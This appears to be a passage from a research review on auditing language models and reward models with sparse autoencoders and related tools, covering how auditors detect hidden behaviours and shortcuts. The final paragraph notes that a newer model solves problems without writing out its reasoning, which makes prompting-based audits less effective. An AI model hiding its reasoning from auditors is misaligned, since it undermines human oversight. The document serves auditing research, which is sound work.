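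Interpreting latents matters much less when a contrast has already selected them. One of the latents that SteerRM suppressed responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. Its automatic description was "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". This would have misled an auditor who had only the description, but it made no difference to SteerRM. In AuditBench, the agent had to form a hypothesis from such descriptions. A more capable agent might do this better, and so might a person, as in SHIFT, where the judges also knew the task well.

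The instructions to the interpreter can also hide a shortcut. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained an SAE on a reward model for safety and ranked its features by how differently they responded to preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated how relevant each top feature was to safety, and the researchers kept only those with the highest rating. In a sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings matched people's in more than 80% of cases. This filter suits their purpose of improving safety data, but it discards features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers and are unrelated to safety, which an auditor looking for shortcuts would want to examine.

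Published SAEs are convenient, but they describe the model they were trained on, which may differ from the audited model. For this reason, SteerRM searched only the first ten layers. AuditBench used public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, which probably had no direction specific to a behaviour that the researchers added later. Training an SAE on the audited model avoids this problem, but if the training data are too narrow, the SAE may fit the quirks of a small sample, as with the finished solutions. As a compromise, SAFER trained its SAE first on general text and then on the safety data, using the reward model's activations both times. Even then, the auditor needs to repeat the training because latents can differ between runs.

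In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers paraphrased pairs of responses until a reward model reversed its preference, then trained classifiers to recognise the altered pairs. On safety data, classifiers that used features from an SAE trained on the reward model's own activations were right 92% to 95% of the time. Classifiers that used the raw activations were right 51% to 56% of the time, little better than guessing. The SAE encodes each word separately before averaging, which may preserve brief signals that averaging the raw activations would blur.

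Detecting the altered pairs was much easier than repairing the scores. In a reward model based on Qwen3-4B, suppressing the suspicious features restored the right preference in 44% of the paraphrased pairs, but accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 83.0% to 59.6%. A learned correction to the score left benchmark accuracy unchanged but restored the right preference in only 33% of the pairs. The classifiers had trained on examples of the same kind of alteration, so this is another success at detecting a problem that was already known.

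Newer tools may make it easier to search for unknown behaviours. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the sparse code with a written description, from which a second network must reconstruct the activation. Agents given these descriptions did better on an auditing benchmark than the comparison agents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that even individual neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours, without training a dictionary. Future comparisons should therefore include individual neurons as well as prompting, to show whether training the SAE was worth the effort.

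Prompting may lose its advantage, because it depends on models revealing something in what they write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider it unclear whether current methods for examining a model's internals are good enough to detect failures that behavioural tests miss. For now, an auditor with limited time should probably start with varied prompts, then use latents to suggest further questions if those reveal nothing.
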